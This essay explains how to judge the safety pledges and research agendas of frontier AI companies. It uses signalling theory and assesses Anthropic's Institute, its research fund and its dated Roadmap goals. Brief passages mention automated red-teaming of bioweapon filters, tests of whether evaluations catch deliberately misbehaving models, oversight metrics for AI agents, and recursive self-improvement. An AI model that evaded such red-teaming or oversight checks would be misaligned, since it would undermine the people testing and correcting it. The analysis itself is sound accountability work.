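# Published priorities of AI companies: whether to publish them and how to judge them

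## What companies publish about their priorities and when it is credible

The handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, are called frontier developers. They publish research agendas, safety goals with dates, promises to hold back a model under certain conditions, and opinions on what governments should do. Most of these statements are voluntary, and a company can usually change its own. Governments, customers and job applicants rely on them anyway, because outsiders see little of how a frontier developer tests its models, secures them or divides up its computing power.

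By 2020, many technology companies had adopted ethics principles for AI. Brundage, Avin and colleagues objected in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) that these principles were not binding, that it was often unclear what actions they required, and that outsiders could rarely tell whether a company followed them. Companies have since become more specific, though unevenly. Several now have a safety framework, which is a published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023.

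### Six kinds of statement

Anthropic, which publishes more of this material than its rivals, supplies an example of nearly every kind.

A focus area is a subject that a company says it will work on, without stating a result or date. In *Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute*, Anthropic (2026) listed four for its in-house group on AI's effects on society. Under them it listed many open questions, such as how to run a "fire drill" for the moment when AI research begins to speed itself up. For a public goal, a company states a result and usually a date, but says only that it is aiming for that result. One goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is to have, by January 1, 2027, a system that investigates attacks on its products with little or no human help.

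In a commitment, a company says it will or will not do something, so that people can later judge whether it kept its word. In the same roadmap, Anthropic writes that its protections for today's most powerful models will stay at least as rigorous as they are now. A conditional commitment applies only if something happens first. For example, Anthropic says it will extend those protections to more uses of its models if it determines that the models could significantly help expert-backed teams make chemical or biological weapons far more damaging than COVID-19.

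Companies also make recommendations to the whole industry. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has a chapter of them. Other statements describe legal duties, whose terms are set by someone other than the company. The newsletter The Deep View reported on an Illinois measure that brings independent audits and legal penalties for frontier developers that fall short.

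The differences are easiest to see when the subject stays the same, so every row of the table is about model security. Model security largely means stopping thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The first three rows paraphrase Anthropic's roadmap, and the last three are invented.

| Kind of statement | How model security reads | What would count as a failure |
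|---|---|---|
| Focus area | We work on preventing theft, sabotage and manipulation of our models | Hardly anything, short of dropping the subject |
| Public goal | By July 1, 2027 we aim to make a strong majority of a list of security improvements | The date passes without them, though the company promised only to try |
| Commitment | Our protections will be at least as rigorous as today's | The company weakens them |
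| Conditional commitment | If a model can do X, we will guard its weights to standard Y before we use it | The model can do X and the company uses it at a lower standard |
| Recommendation | Every developer of such models should guard the weights to standard Y | Nothing that the company itself does |
| Legal duty | A developer must guard the weights to standard Y or pay a fine | A regulator or court finds a breach |

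Companies mix "will", "aim" and "expect" on a single page, and a hurried reader can take all three for promises. Even a plain "will" may cover less than it seems to. Anthropic, for example, commits to keeping up the rigor of its protections but adds that it cannot assure any particular level of effectiveness against future attackers. That is a fair admission about security, but it makes the commitment one about effort, which is hard to see from outside.

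The form of a statement also does not settle whether to believe it. A dated goal from a company that usually meets its dates may deserve more trust than a commitment that nobody outside the company can inspect. An older body of theory addresses when to believe such statements, most of it about employers, house buyers and nuclear powers.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when the speaker knows more than the listener and wants something slightly different, cheap talk can at best convey which of several ranges the truth lies in.

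For example, suppose a company's commitment to safety lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the company knows the value. The public wants to trust the company exactly as much as it deserves, and the company wants 0.1 more than that. Exact figures wouldn't be credible, because a company at 0.5 would claim 0.6 and the public, knowing this, would discount the claim. Two vague messages can be credible. Companies below 0.3 call safety "a concern", and the public trusts them at 0.15, the average for that range. Companies above 0.3 call it "our top priority", and the public trusts them at 0.65, again the average. A company at exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so no company gains by switching messages. But if companies want 0.25 more trust than they deserve, they all say "top priority" and the public learns nothing from it.

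A company's statements can be informative even when a false one carries no penalty, and Crawford and Sobel showed that they are more informative the closer the interests of the two sides are. A list of research questions about jobs is probably believable without further evidence, since a company has little to gain by faking it. But an outsider should give very little weight to a company's word alone that it would hold back a profitable model that a rival is about to match.

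### Costly signals and tied hands

A costly signal could persuade the outsider more. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considered an employer who can see how much schooling applicants have but not how productive they are. Less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive ones 2. An amount *y* of schooling costs the less productive *y* in money and effort, and the more productive half that. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least some level *y\** of schooling and 1 to everyone else. The less productive then stay away from school if 2 − *y\** is less than 1, and the more productive attend if 2 − *y\**/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold whenever *y\** lies between 1 and 2, and the employer can then tell from applicants' schooling how productive they are. Schooling makes nobody more productive in this example, and it works as a signal only because it costs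 less productive workers more.

*Signaling Games* (2007), a survey of the theory, gives the standard names for the possible outcomes. In a separating equilibrium, different types of sender send different signals, and in a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same signal.

People who invoke costly signals often leave out the condition that the signal must cost less for senders who have the quality it signals. Outsiders learn little from an expensive safety program if a company that cared only about its image would buy the same program at the same price. Spence also limited his model to people who enter the market too rarely to earn a reputation for honest signaling. Frontier developers are few and publish year after year, so their reputations can help outsiders judge them, much as schooling helps employers judge Spence's job applicants.

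Another way to be believed is to change one's own incentives. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to convince the seller that he will pay no more than $16,000. Simply saying so won't convince the seller. But if he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, any higher price would cost him over $21,000 with the forfeit, which is more than the house is worth to him. His claim is then true, and he only has to show the seller the bet to prove it.

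Schelling saw two ways this could fail, and both matter for AI companies. The seller can pay the third party to call off the bet, so the commitment holds only if the third party refuses to release the buyer. And when the stake is the buyer's reputation, other people must be able to see both the promise and the outcome, so the commitment fails if the outcome is inherently hard to observe. A company that can revise its own safety policy is in effect both the buyer and the third party, because it can release itself from the commitment. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's framework, an employee concedes that it had been easy to see the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", although Anthropic could always revise it.

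Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) combined the two ideas and applied them to heads of state. Leaders can tie their hands, which is costly only if they later back down, or sink costs immediately, for example by mobilizing troops. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied this to AI, using the four categories in Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021). A company ties its hands by publicly committing to test its models and sinks costs by building test facilities. Installment costs recur in the future, as with continuing checks on AI systems or accounting for the chips in a data center. Reducible costs come up front but can be offset over time, as with investment in making models more interpretable, so that people can follow their inner workings.

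The brief's main company example was Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similar, forgoing revenue. The example illustrates both the idea and its weakness, because outsiders had to guess how much revenue Anthropic lost and whether a less scrupulous company in the same position would have lost more. A recent case raises the same doubt. In April 2026, according to DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, published at the University of Maryland, Anthropic decided against a broad release of Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking abilities and gave access to selected partners instead. A cautious company would do that, but so might one that mainly feared lawsuits. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* itself warns that companies may calculate costs differently from governments, which makes their signals harder to interpret.

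### A pledge with and without a penalty

Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to pledge to delay any model that fails a security test. The numbers here are made up, and their units do not matter. A pledge that outsiders believe is worth 10 to the company in customers, recruits and friendlier regulators. If a model fails the test, delaying it costs 12 in lost sales. The sincere company values the harm that a delay prevents at 14, so it comes out 2 ahead by delaying, whether or not it has made the pledge. The insincere company places no value on preventing that harm and seeks a reputation for safety that its conduct does not earn, which critics call safety-washing.

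| | Stay silent | Pledge and keep it | Pledge and break it, no penalty | Pledge and break it, penalty of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere company | 2 | 12 | 10 | −5 |
| Insincere company | 0 | −2 | 10 | −5 |

With no penalty, the insincere company does best to pledge and then break its word, while the sincere company pledges and keeps it. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the pledge which company they are dealing with. They may discount it, so that it earns 5 instead of 10, but the companies give up nothing by making it, so both still gain and go on pledging.

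With a penalty of 15, the insincere company loses 5 if it breaks the pledge and 2 if it keeps it, so it stays silent. The sincere company still gets 12. Only sincere companies pledge, so outsiders are right to reward the pledge in full.

The penalty has to be larger than what a company gains from the pledge, even after allowing for breaches that nobody notices. If outsiders detect only half of them, a penalty of 15 amounts to 7.5 on average, and an insincere company will again make the pledge and break it. But a very large penalty can also deter sincere companies, because they sometimes miss a target by accident. At a penalty of 100, a sincere company with more than a one-in-ten chance of an accidental miss would do better not to pledge.

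A pledge can also be useful when it fails as a signal. If a delay costs only 8 and the penalty of 15 is in place, the insincere company gains 2 by pledging and keeping its word. Outsiders still cannot tell the two companies apart, but both companies delay, which is presumably what outsiders wanted.

The example so far treats the numbers as fixed, but in AI they change. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines a credible commitment as one that the other side believes will hold, and describes two things that can weaken it. The paper is about whether the United States could reassure rival states that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them, but the reasoning also applies to companies. The first problem is a shift in power. What a party stands to lose may look large today but be trivial once AI has made that party far richer or stronger. If the delay in the example comes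 to cost 120 in lost sales, even the sincere company will break its pledge and pay the 15. The second is a shift in type, meaning that the people in charge change, or change their minds. A penalty helps with this problem. If new managers value the prevented harm at 5 instead of 14, keeping the pledge leaves them 7 worse off and breaking it leaves them 15 worse off, so they keep it.

Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues against Schelling's picture of the Cold War that governments mostly avoided tying their hands as tightly as possible, because they wanted to be able to stay out of the wrong war. Companies often have a similarly good reason to keep their commitments flexible, since a security measure that looked vital two years ago may turn out to be pointless. But a company under pressure from competitors can give the same reason, and an outsider can hardly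 tell the cases apart unless the company states what it changed and why.

### Making claims that others can check

A penalty also needs somebody who can find the breach. To make this easier, Brundage, who then worked at OpenAI, and his colleagues asked developers to make verifiable claims, meaning statements that are precise enough to be false and that people can test with evidence and arguments. They pointed out that airline passengers trust the laws, technologies and institutions around an aircraft maker rather than its advertising about safety.

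Their sample claims range from a promise to follow data protocols that the company has already specified, which an inspector could test, to a promise to act broadly in line with society's interests, which nobody could test. They wanted an explicit argument connecting each claim to its evidence, as in the safety cases that nuclear and aviation engineers write, where each step from the test results to "this is safe" is open to challenge. They made ten recommendations for producing the evidence, including outside audits, payments to people who find flaws, shared reports of AI incidents, and a detailed measurement of the computing power used in a single project. Without that measurement, nobody can check a company's promise to devote a given share of its computing power to safety.

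Brundage and colleagues did not think verification would be enough, since some important claims cannot be verified and companies would still need outside pressure to behave well. Security claims pose a separate problem, because the evidence that would satisfy the public might also help a thief.

### Six questions to ask of a statement

Between them, these arguments suggest what to ask when a company publishes a priority.

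1. Is the result one that a stranger could check? If two fair-minded people could look at the same facts and disagree about whether the company had done it, the company has staked very little.

2. Is there a date or a trigger? A goal without a date is never late. A trigger that the company alone can declare to have been reached is weaker than one that others can see.

3. What does it cost to make or keep? The cost that counts is the one that an insincere company would find harder to bear. Spending, staffing, releases and lobbying help here, since they show a company's revealed priorities, which may differ from its published ones.

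4. Who judges, and with what access? A company may grade itself. Outsiders may score it on public evidence, which is mostly what it has chosen to disclose. Or an auditor may check its claims against information that the public never sees.

5. Can the company change it, and is the change recorded with reasons? Anthropic, for one, keeps a dated log of changes to its roadmap, including a deadline that it moved from May to September 2026 and its explanation for moving it.

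6. What happens if it is missed? The answer may be a fine, a lost contract, some bad press or nothing at all, and with nothing at all the insincere company in the example was happy to pledge.

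## The Anthropic Institute's focus areas

The Anthropic Institute's research agenda consists almost entirely of focus areas, which are hard to fail at. But Anthropic attached three promises about what the Institute would publish, which outsiders can now compare with seven months of publications.

Anthropic launched the Institute in March 2026 under Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company. It brought together three existing research teams: the Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of what AI models can do; Societal Impacts, which studies how people use AI; and Economic Research. The new hires included Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia, and Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI. The Institute published its agenda on May 7.

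### Four areas and three promises

The economic diffusion area covers who adopts AI and how adoption affects jobs and wages. Anthropic asks, for instance, how people will become experts in law or programming if AI does the junior work that used to train them. It also asks whether companies and governments could slow AI's spread through a particular industry, much as central banks use interest rates to moderate inflation, and whether doing so would benefit the public.

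The threats and resilience area covers AI abilities that can help both attackers and defenders. One question is whether AI gives attackers a lasting advantage in hacking and biology. Another is how regulators and insurers, who take years to respond, can keep up with AI abilities that advance in months. Anthropic also asks what an AI crisis would require in place of the Cold War hotline between the White House and the Kremlin.

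In the focus area "AI systems in the wild", the Institute plans to study how AI changes the people who use it. People's beliefs and writing may grow more alike if a large part of the population consults the same few models. People who defer to AI may also get worse at critical thinking. The Institute also plans to study the law on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Anthropic suggests that naval law on abandoned ships may be relevant to agents that run without human oversight.

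The last area, AI-driven research and development, concerns AI systems that help build their successors. Anthropic wants to know how to measure the speed of AI research and which measurements would give early warning of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better versions of themselves. It also asks whether governments or companies should have the power to slow that process.

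Anthropic then says that the Institute will share three things:

1. More detailed data from the Anthropic Economic Index, its series on how people use Claude, at shorter intervals, to serve as an early warning of disruption to jobs.
2. Research on the parts of society that most need investment to withstand new security threats from AI.
3. More detail on how AI tools have sped up Anthropic's own work, with ideas about what recursive self-improvement could mean.

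These are commitments, but they have no dates. The agenda also has no budget, headcount or test of success, and nothing on who may block a study's publication. It lists 35 topics, most with several questions, so without staff numbers an outsider can't tell which ones anyone is working on.

Anthropic calls the focus areas a "living agenda" and expects to revise them as evidence and feedback come in. This is sensible for research, since a good answer often changes the next question. However, the agenda has only a "last updated" date and no log of changes like the one Anthropic keeps for its dated safety goals, so a question could be removed without explanation.

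### Influence inside the company

Anthropic also writes that the Institute "will shape the decisions Anthropic makes", for example by leading it to publish data it would otherwise keep private or to change how it releases technology. It mentions Project Glasswing, in which its model Claude Mythos Preview has searched important software for security flaws. When the Institute opened, Ekpotu (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI's Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society* that its success would depend on whether Anthropic let the findings change what it does. Outsiders will find that hard to judge, because companies rarely explain which research changed a decision.

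Anthropic wrote the research agenda together with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that is supposed to hold the company to its mission of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The trustees elect some of Anthropic's directors. When they appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, in July, Anthropic (2026) explained that the trustees are independent of its management and investors and own no shares in the company. Anthropic expects the Institute's work to become an increasingly important source for them.

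The Institute's researchers could be a great help to trustees who want to question management, because they have plenty of the information trustees need. But the researchers work for that same management, and the agenda contains no procedure for bringing findings to the trustees and no duty for the trustees to respond. The Trust does publish its own views in a closing commentary to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned yearly series in which the company assesses itself against its charter.

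### What Anthropic has published since May

The Institute's three founding teams also publish under their own names, so any count of its output depends on which works are included. The table includes works that Anthropic published between May 8 and December 5, 2026, if their title or summary matches a topic on the agenda. It excludes policy proposals, opinion polls, funding announcements and research on how to train models. Each work appears under one area. The middle column lists works in the Institute's own section of Anthropic's website, and the right-hand column lists related work from elsewhere in the company, such as publications on Anthropic's *Research* page.

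| Area | In the Institute's section | Related work elsewhere at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Economic diffusion | 1: scenarios for the US economy in 2030 | 4: two publications from the Economic Index, a study of coding agents and expertise, a review of worker retraining |
| Threats and resilience | 0 | 1: an update on Project Glasswing |
| AI systems in the wild | 0 | 3: Claude's values across languages, problems among interacting agents, outside studies of Claude's use |
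| AI-driven research and development | 2: AI's part in Anthropic's own work, measurements of the pace of development | 4: coding agents in social science, agents in biology, protein design and chemistry, data on model training |

That makes at least three works from the Institute proper and at least twelve related ones. The count leaves out, for example, a study of what work robots can do, which is featured on Anthropic's *Economics* page, and a test of whether AI can control a drone, which a broader reading of "threats" would include. It also gives a short blog post the same weight as a long report.

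The third promise, about Anthropic's own work, has the clearest results. *When AI builds itself*, an undated Institute report with data up to May 2026, contains figures that nobody outside the company could have collected. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI.

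The report also includes reasons to discount these numbers. Anthropic says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, and that the true effect in March was probably somewhat below the staff's estimate. Anthropic also qualifies the results of a test of research judgment. Researchers found 129 moments when a colleague had taken a detour during an investigation, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. In 64% of these cases, a separate Claude that could see how the work had turned out preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's. But it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time in 127 other moments, where the human's choice had been strong, so the first result alone would make the models' judgment look much better than it is.

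Outside researchers have been more critical of this kind of evidence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and concluded that a staff survey in it provided little evidence about risk. It objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and cited its own research on how badly people estimate such things. Researchers also disagree about what the estimates would imply if they were right. Anthropic had calculated that the productivity gain from AI assistance would have to be roughly ten times as large to double the overall pace of AI progress. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research was very skeptical of this and guessed that staff working about five times as fast would be enough. If so, a true fourfold gain would already bring Anthropic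 close to doubling the pace.

In September the Institute moved from surveys to measurements that other companies could adopt. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a company divides up its computing power. It includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. Wheatley (2026) covered the proposal in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organizations, who would monitor such numbers with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Outsiders would then no longer have to take the Institute's figures on trust.

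Anthropic has at least partly kept its promise about the Economic Index by publishing more detailed data. For the report *Cadences*, it sampled conversations by the hour for the first time, to learn when people turn to Claude and what they produce, and another publication covers Canada. Hourly samples don't show that the data comes out more often, because a report that appears twice a year can include them. The promise of early warning can't be tested until a disruption occurs and people can check whether the Index showed it before official statistics did.

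The fifteen works do the least to fulfill the promise about resilience, which was to study which areas of society most need investment. Anthropic's update on Project Glasswing is relevant, because Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software flaws in its first weeks, and the hard part of defense became fixing flaws fast enough. That suggests one place where money would help, but none of the works compares areas such as hospitals, water systems and banks.

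The Institute has since also promised, in *When AI builds itself*, that Anthropic will organize conversations about recursive self-improvement "in the coming months" with policymakers, researchers, civil society and other AI companies, and publish the results. The works in the table include no record of those conversations.

### The $200 million research fund

Anthropic has also offered to pay other people to study AI's economic effects. In Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), dated July 22, the company commits $200 million to outside research on ways to prepare society for them. The fund has five priorities:

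1. How employers bring AI into the workplace, and who captures the gains.
2. Retraining and other help for people changing jobs.
3. Income support for workers whom AI displaces, possibly for long periods.
4. Ways to give workers a stake in AI-driven growth, such as capital accounts or dividends.
5. Public investment, including guaranteed jobs and services such as libraries and community health.

Most grants are to be between $5 million and $30 million, which would mean between 7 and 40 grants. Anthropic won't fund anything below $1 million, because it learned from a smaller predecessor program that it could not manage many small grants at once. Universities, research institutes and experienced nonprofits can apply, but individuals cannot apply on their own behalf. Grants this large can pay for experiments that few academic funders would support. One suggestion is a "fire drill" in which a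 state rapidly expands its best training programs to find out whether they still work at that scale.

Some of the suggested research could cost Anthropic money. For example, the topics include who would bear the burden of taxes on computing power or automation, and how such taxes would affect AI adoption. Good evidence on these questions might make it easier for a government to tax Anthropic.

Anthropic has committed the $200 million, but its July agenda lists no grantees, no payments and no date by which the money will be spent. In October, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) still described the sum as committed. Outsiders can check whether Anthropic is keeping its word by looking for a list of awards with amounts and dates, and later for the studies themselves. Since there is no deadline, slow spending would not break the commitment.

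In October, Anthropic announced a separate and potentially much larger pledge. If stockholders approved, it would put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, and its board could add another 2% each time the company's value rose by half above a set baseline. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or give money directly to particular groups of people. It is a wholly owned company, and putting shares into it likewise does not yet give money to anyone else.

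### Whether in-house research can hurt the company

The case for doing this research inside a company is that the company has data outsiders lack. Only Anthropic, for example, could have reported what share of its code Claude writes. In a post about sharing usage data, Anthropic writes that outsiders can use either the analyses AI companies publish, which tend to answer the companies' own questions, or public collections of conversations, which overrepresent casual use.

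However, the people who have the data also decide what to release, and a list of publications doesn't show what a company chose to leave out. At the launch, Anthropic promised to report "candidly" on what it learned. Readers can test that promise by looking for published findings that are unwelcome to the company.

Anthropic has published some findings that are unwelcome to the public but do the company little commercial harm. In its *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, the cases with the fastest economic growth are bad for the wages and job prospects of knowledge workers. In a poll of nearly 52,000 Americans, Anthropic (2026) found that 64% feared AI would cause job losses, the most common fear in every state. But a forecast that AI will do the work of lawyers and analysts also implies strong demand for Claude. A study showing that heavy use of Claude weakens people's critical thinking,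 or that firms gain less from it than they pay, would be much better evidence of candor, and both subjects fall within the Institute's agenda.

Anthropic has let some outside researchers look for such findings. In spring 2026 it ran a pilot in which groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR designed their own studies, each using roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude. Their contracts allow them to publish results that are inconvenient for Anthropic. The company can review drafts only for user privacy, confidential information, details that could help people misuse Claude, and accuracy. The Stanford group found that people handed over consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves.

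The researchers' independence was limited. Anthropic chose the three partners. For privacy reasons, the researchers saw no conversations, only categories and percentages that Claude produced in answer to their questions. A badly worded question could produce a misleading category, and no one could read the conversations to catch the mistake. Anthropic also altered or removed a few categories (under 5% in each study) that described how people had got around its safeguards, and told the researchers why. Still, a group with a contract like this can publish something that an employee might have to argue for permission to publish.

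METR later got much deeper access, but most of the evidence behind its conclusions is not public. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of what the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that the redactions existed.

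The same work offers a rare comparison of Anthropic's public and private statements, though in a company risk report and not an Institute publication. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, added that the speed-up might plausibly exceed that factor. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If Brinsa's account is right, readers of the public version came away more certain than Anthropic was, even though it had only left out a qualification.

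Money may add to the pressure. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, cites experts who said in November, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, that its structure left it wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test would come when the public benefit "becomes costly". The Institute might face that test if it had a damaging study ready just before a quarterly earnings report.

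### OpenAI's economic researchers

OpenAI faced a public dispute of this kind in 2024, when it disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for much more capable AI. Fortune (2024) reported that the team's departing leader, Miles Brundage, who had earlier called for verifiable claims, announced the news. The team's economic researchers moved to another part of the company.

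In December 2025 four people anonymously told Wired, for *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the harm AI might do to the economy. They said this had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team. One of the researchers who left was Tom Cunningham, who went in September. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* quotes, by way of Wired, an internal farewell message in which he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm".

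OpenAI replied that it had only broadened the team's scope, and that the team did rigorous work on both AI's benefits and the disruption it causes. Wired also obtained a memo by Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, parts of which the aggregator Briefly reproduces. Kwon wrote that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects but also "build the solutions". He argued that people expected OpenAI to take responsibility for the outcomes because it was not just a research institution but also the leading company putting AI into the world.

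Both accounts can be true, since a team can take on more subjects and still find it harder to publish bad news. Four anonymous sources told a similar story, though they may have grievances, and Kwon's memo reads more like a defense of a new approach than a denial that anything had changed. His argument is reasonable, and Anthropic does something similar when it pairs forecasts of job losses with money for research on remedies. But a finding with no remedy attached may wait a long time for publication. Neither company has offered a list of the studies its researchers proposed and its managers turned down, which would help to settle how often that happens.

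OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, have also published research agendas, though on narrower subjects. OpenAI released one in 2022 on the economic effects of models that write code, and Google DeepMind published its approach to technical AI safety in 2025. OpenAI has also recently been the first to release some internal data. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training, going back to GPT-3.5. Anthropic responded on December 4, when Kaplan (2026) released Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and remarked that AI companies rarely share such data.

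## Anthropic's dated safety goals and its grading of itself

Anthropic's safety goals are easier to judge than the Institute's research questions because they have dates. The company publishes them in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it introduced on February 24, 2026, as part of a rewrite of its safety framework. The rewrite also dropped an earlier commitment to pause development if safeguards fell behind. Since then Anthropic has set twelve public goals and closed seven. It says it achieved six, though under a stricter reading it achieved three.

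### How the Roadmap works

The goals cover security, safeguards against misuse, policy proposals and alignment. Alignment here means making sure that models don't cause harm on their own and that they follow Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's published description of how Claude should behave. For several goals, Anthropic also states how confident it is of succeeding.

When it launched the Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) called these "public goals" rather than "hard commitments" and promised to grade its progress openly. Anthropic is committed to maintaining a Roadmap, because the Responsible Scaling Policy requires it, but not to reaching the goals. The distinction is less clear in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and was still current on December 2. In a table of its plans for when AI can automate AI research, Anthropic lists several of the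 same goals after the words "We will", and in a footnote it calls the contents of the column where they appear "commitments".

Anthropic gives two purposes for publishing the goals. The first is to create a "forcing function", or outside pressure that makes many departments cooperate on work they might otherwise put off. Anthropic admits in the policy that such work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". It says an earlier version of the policy created this kind of pressure and pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The second purpose is to set an example. Anthropic hopes other developers will publish their own goals, and that policymakers and customers will learn where safety practices are heading.

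Anthropic can change the goals whenever it likes, but says it will "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them. This rule depends on motive, which outsiders can rarely judge.

### The seven closed goals

Anthropic logs changes to the Roadmap by date and keeps the original wording of old goals in an archive, *Previous goals*. As of November 24, the log had twelve entries, dated from April 2 to October 19.

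Three of the closed goals concern "moonshot" security research. In February Anthropic set a goal of choosing and starting one to three ambitious projects by April 1, and was "highly confident" that it would. On April 2 it logged that it had started two.

One project was to build a very small model of how Anthropic's research would run under extreme security, with isolated networks, limited remote connections and matching physical controls. The first phase, due May 15, was to produce an inventory of the necessary components and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic moved it to September 30. It said it had shifted people and money to a broader program of security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety, and had come to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

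In October Anthropic wrote that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of this project. It had a prototype and an inventory of controls, and had begun putting those controls into use. But it had spent most of its effort testing how much the restrictions would slow people down, and had not focused on the physical controls. The work seems to have been informative. Anthropic now plans to run some trained models in isolated environments "in the near future", which is much less than isolating all its research but a clear change from its skepticism in May.

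The other project was to build, by September 30, a prototype that could prove an AI output came from a particular set of model weights. That would help reveal whether an attacker had secretly altered a model. Anthropic reports that the prototype works on its live systems, and that a related measure, signing all its internal model traffic, has caught one rare and harmless fault. It has renamed the project from "provable inference" to "inference verification", arguing that the old name suggested too narrow an approach. Outsiders can examine at least some of this work, since Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists an article about the project's progress.

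The goal on data retention concerned customers whose conversations Anthropic agrees not to store, which makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic was to finish an internal report on its retention policies by April 1 and then, within six weeks, either publish a new goal or announce that it wouldn't. It finished the report on March 29 and announced on May 5 that there would be no new goal. It had started a major project to improve data retention for certain future models, and believed that "other internal processes" would keep the project moving. That may be true, but the argument is odd because Anthropic publishes goals in the belief that internal processes aren't enough on their own. Outsiders now have no date by which to expect the improvements.

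Anthropic's policy goal was to share ambitious proposals by July 1 for managing AI risks worldwide, with legal requirements that increase as the risks do. On July 8 it logged that its Advanced AI Framework fulfilled the goal. The entry doesn't give the framework's publication date, so Anthropic may have published it on time and only updated the page later.

The red-teaming goal is the clearest success. Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic already paid outsiders through a bug bounty to look for ways around its safeguards, and by January 1, 2027, it wanted an internal method that worked at least as well as the hundreds of bounty participants combined. It was only moderately confident of meeting the goal because this was a research problem. Anthropic completed it on October 6, 2026, almost three months early.

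Anthropic tested its automated system on eight questions from its bounties, using three generations of the filters that block help with biological weapons, for 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. These results are impressive, but the comparisons reuse the same eight questions, so they are less varied than 24 separate questions would be. The original goal also mentioned chemical weapons, but the reported comparisons cover only biological ones. Anthropic plans to publish a fuller account.

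The goal on Claude's Constitution, due on October 1, had several parts:

- Keep the published Constitution up to date.
- Check a representative sample of training data against it.
- Use interpretability in alignment tests.
- Thoroughly challenge Anthropic's own arguments that its models are safe, probably by checking whether its tests catch models that researchers have deliberately made to misbehave.

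Anthropic reports that it kept the document current and made interpretability an important part of its tests. It challenged its safety arguments less extensively than it had intended. It checked the training data for a while, but stopped checking routinely because it found nothing that other reviews had missed. On October 19 it retired the goal to reconsider which goals are most effective for alignment.

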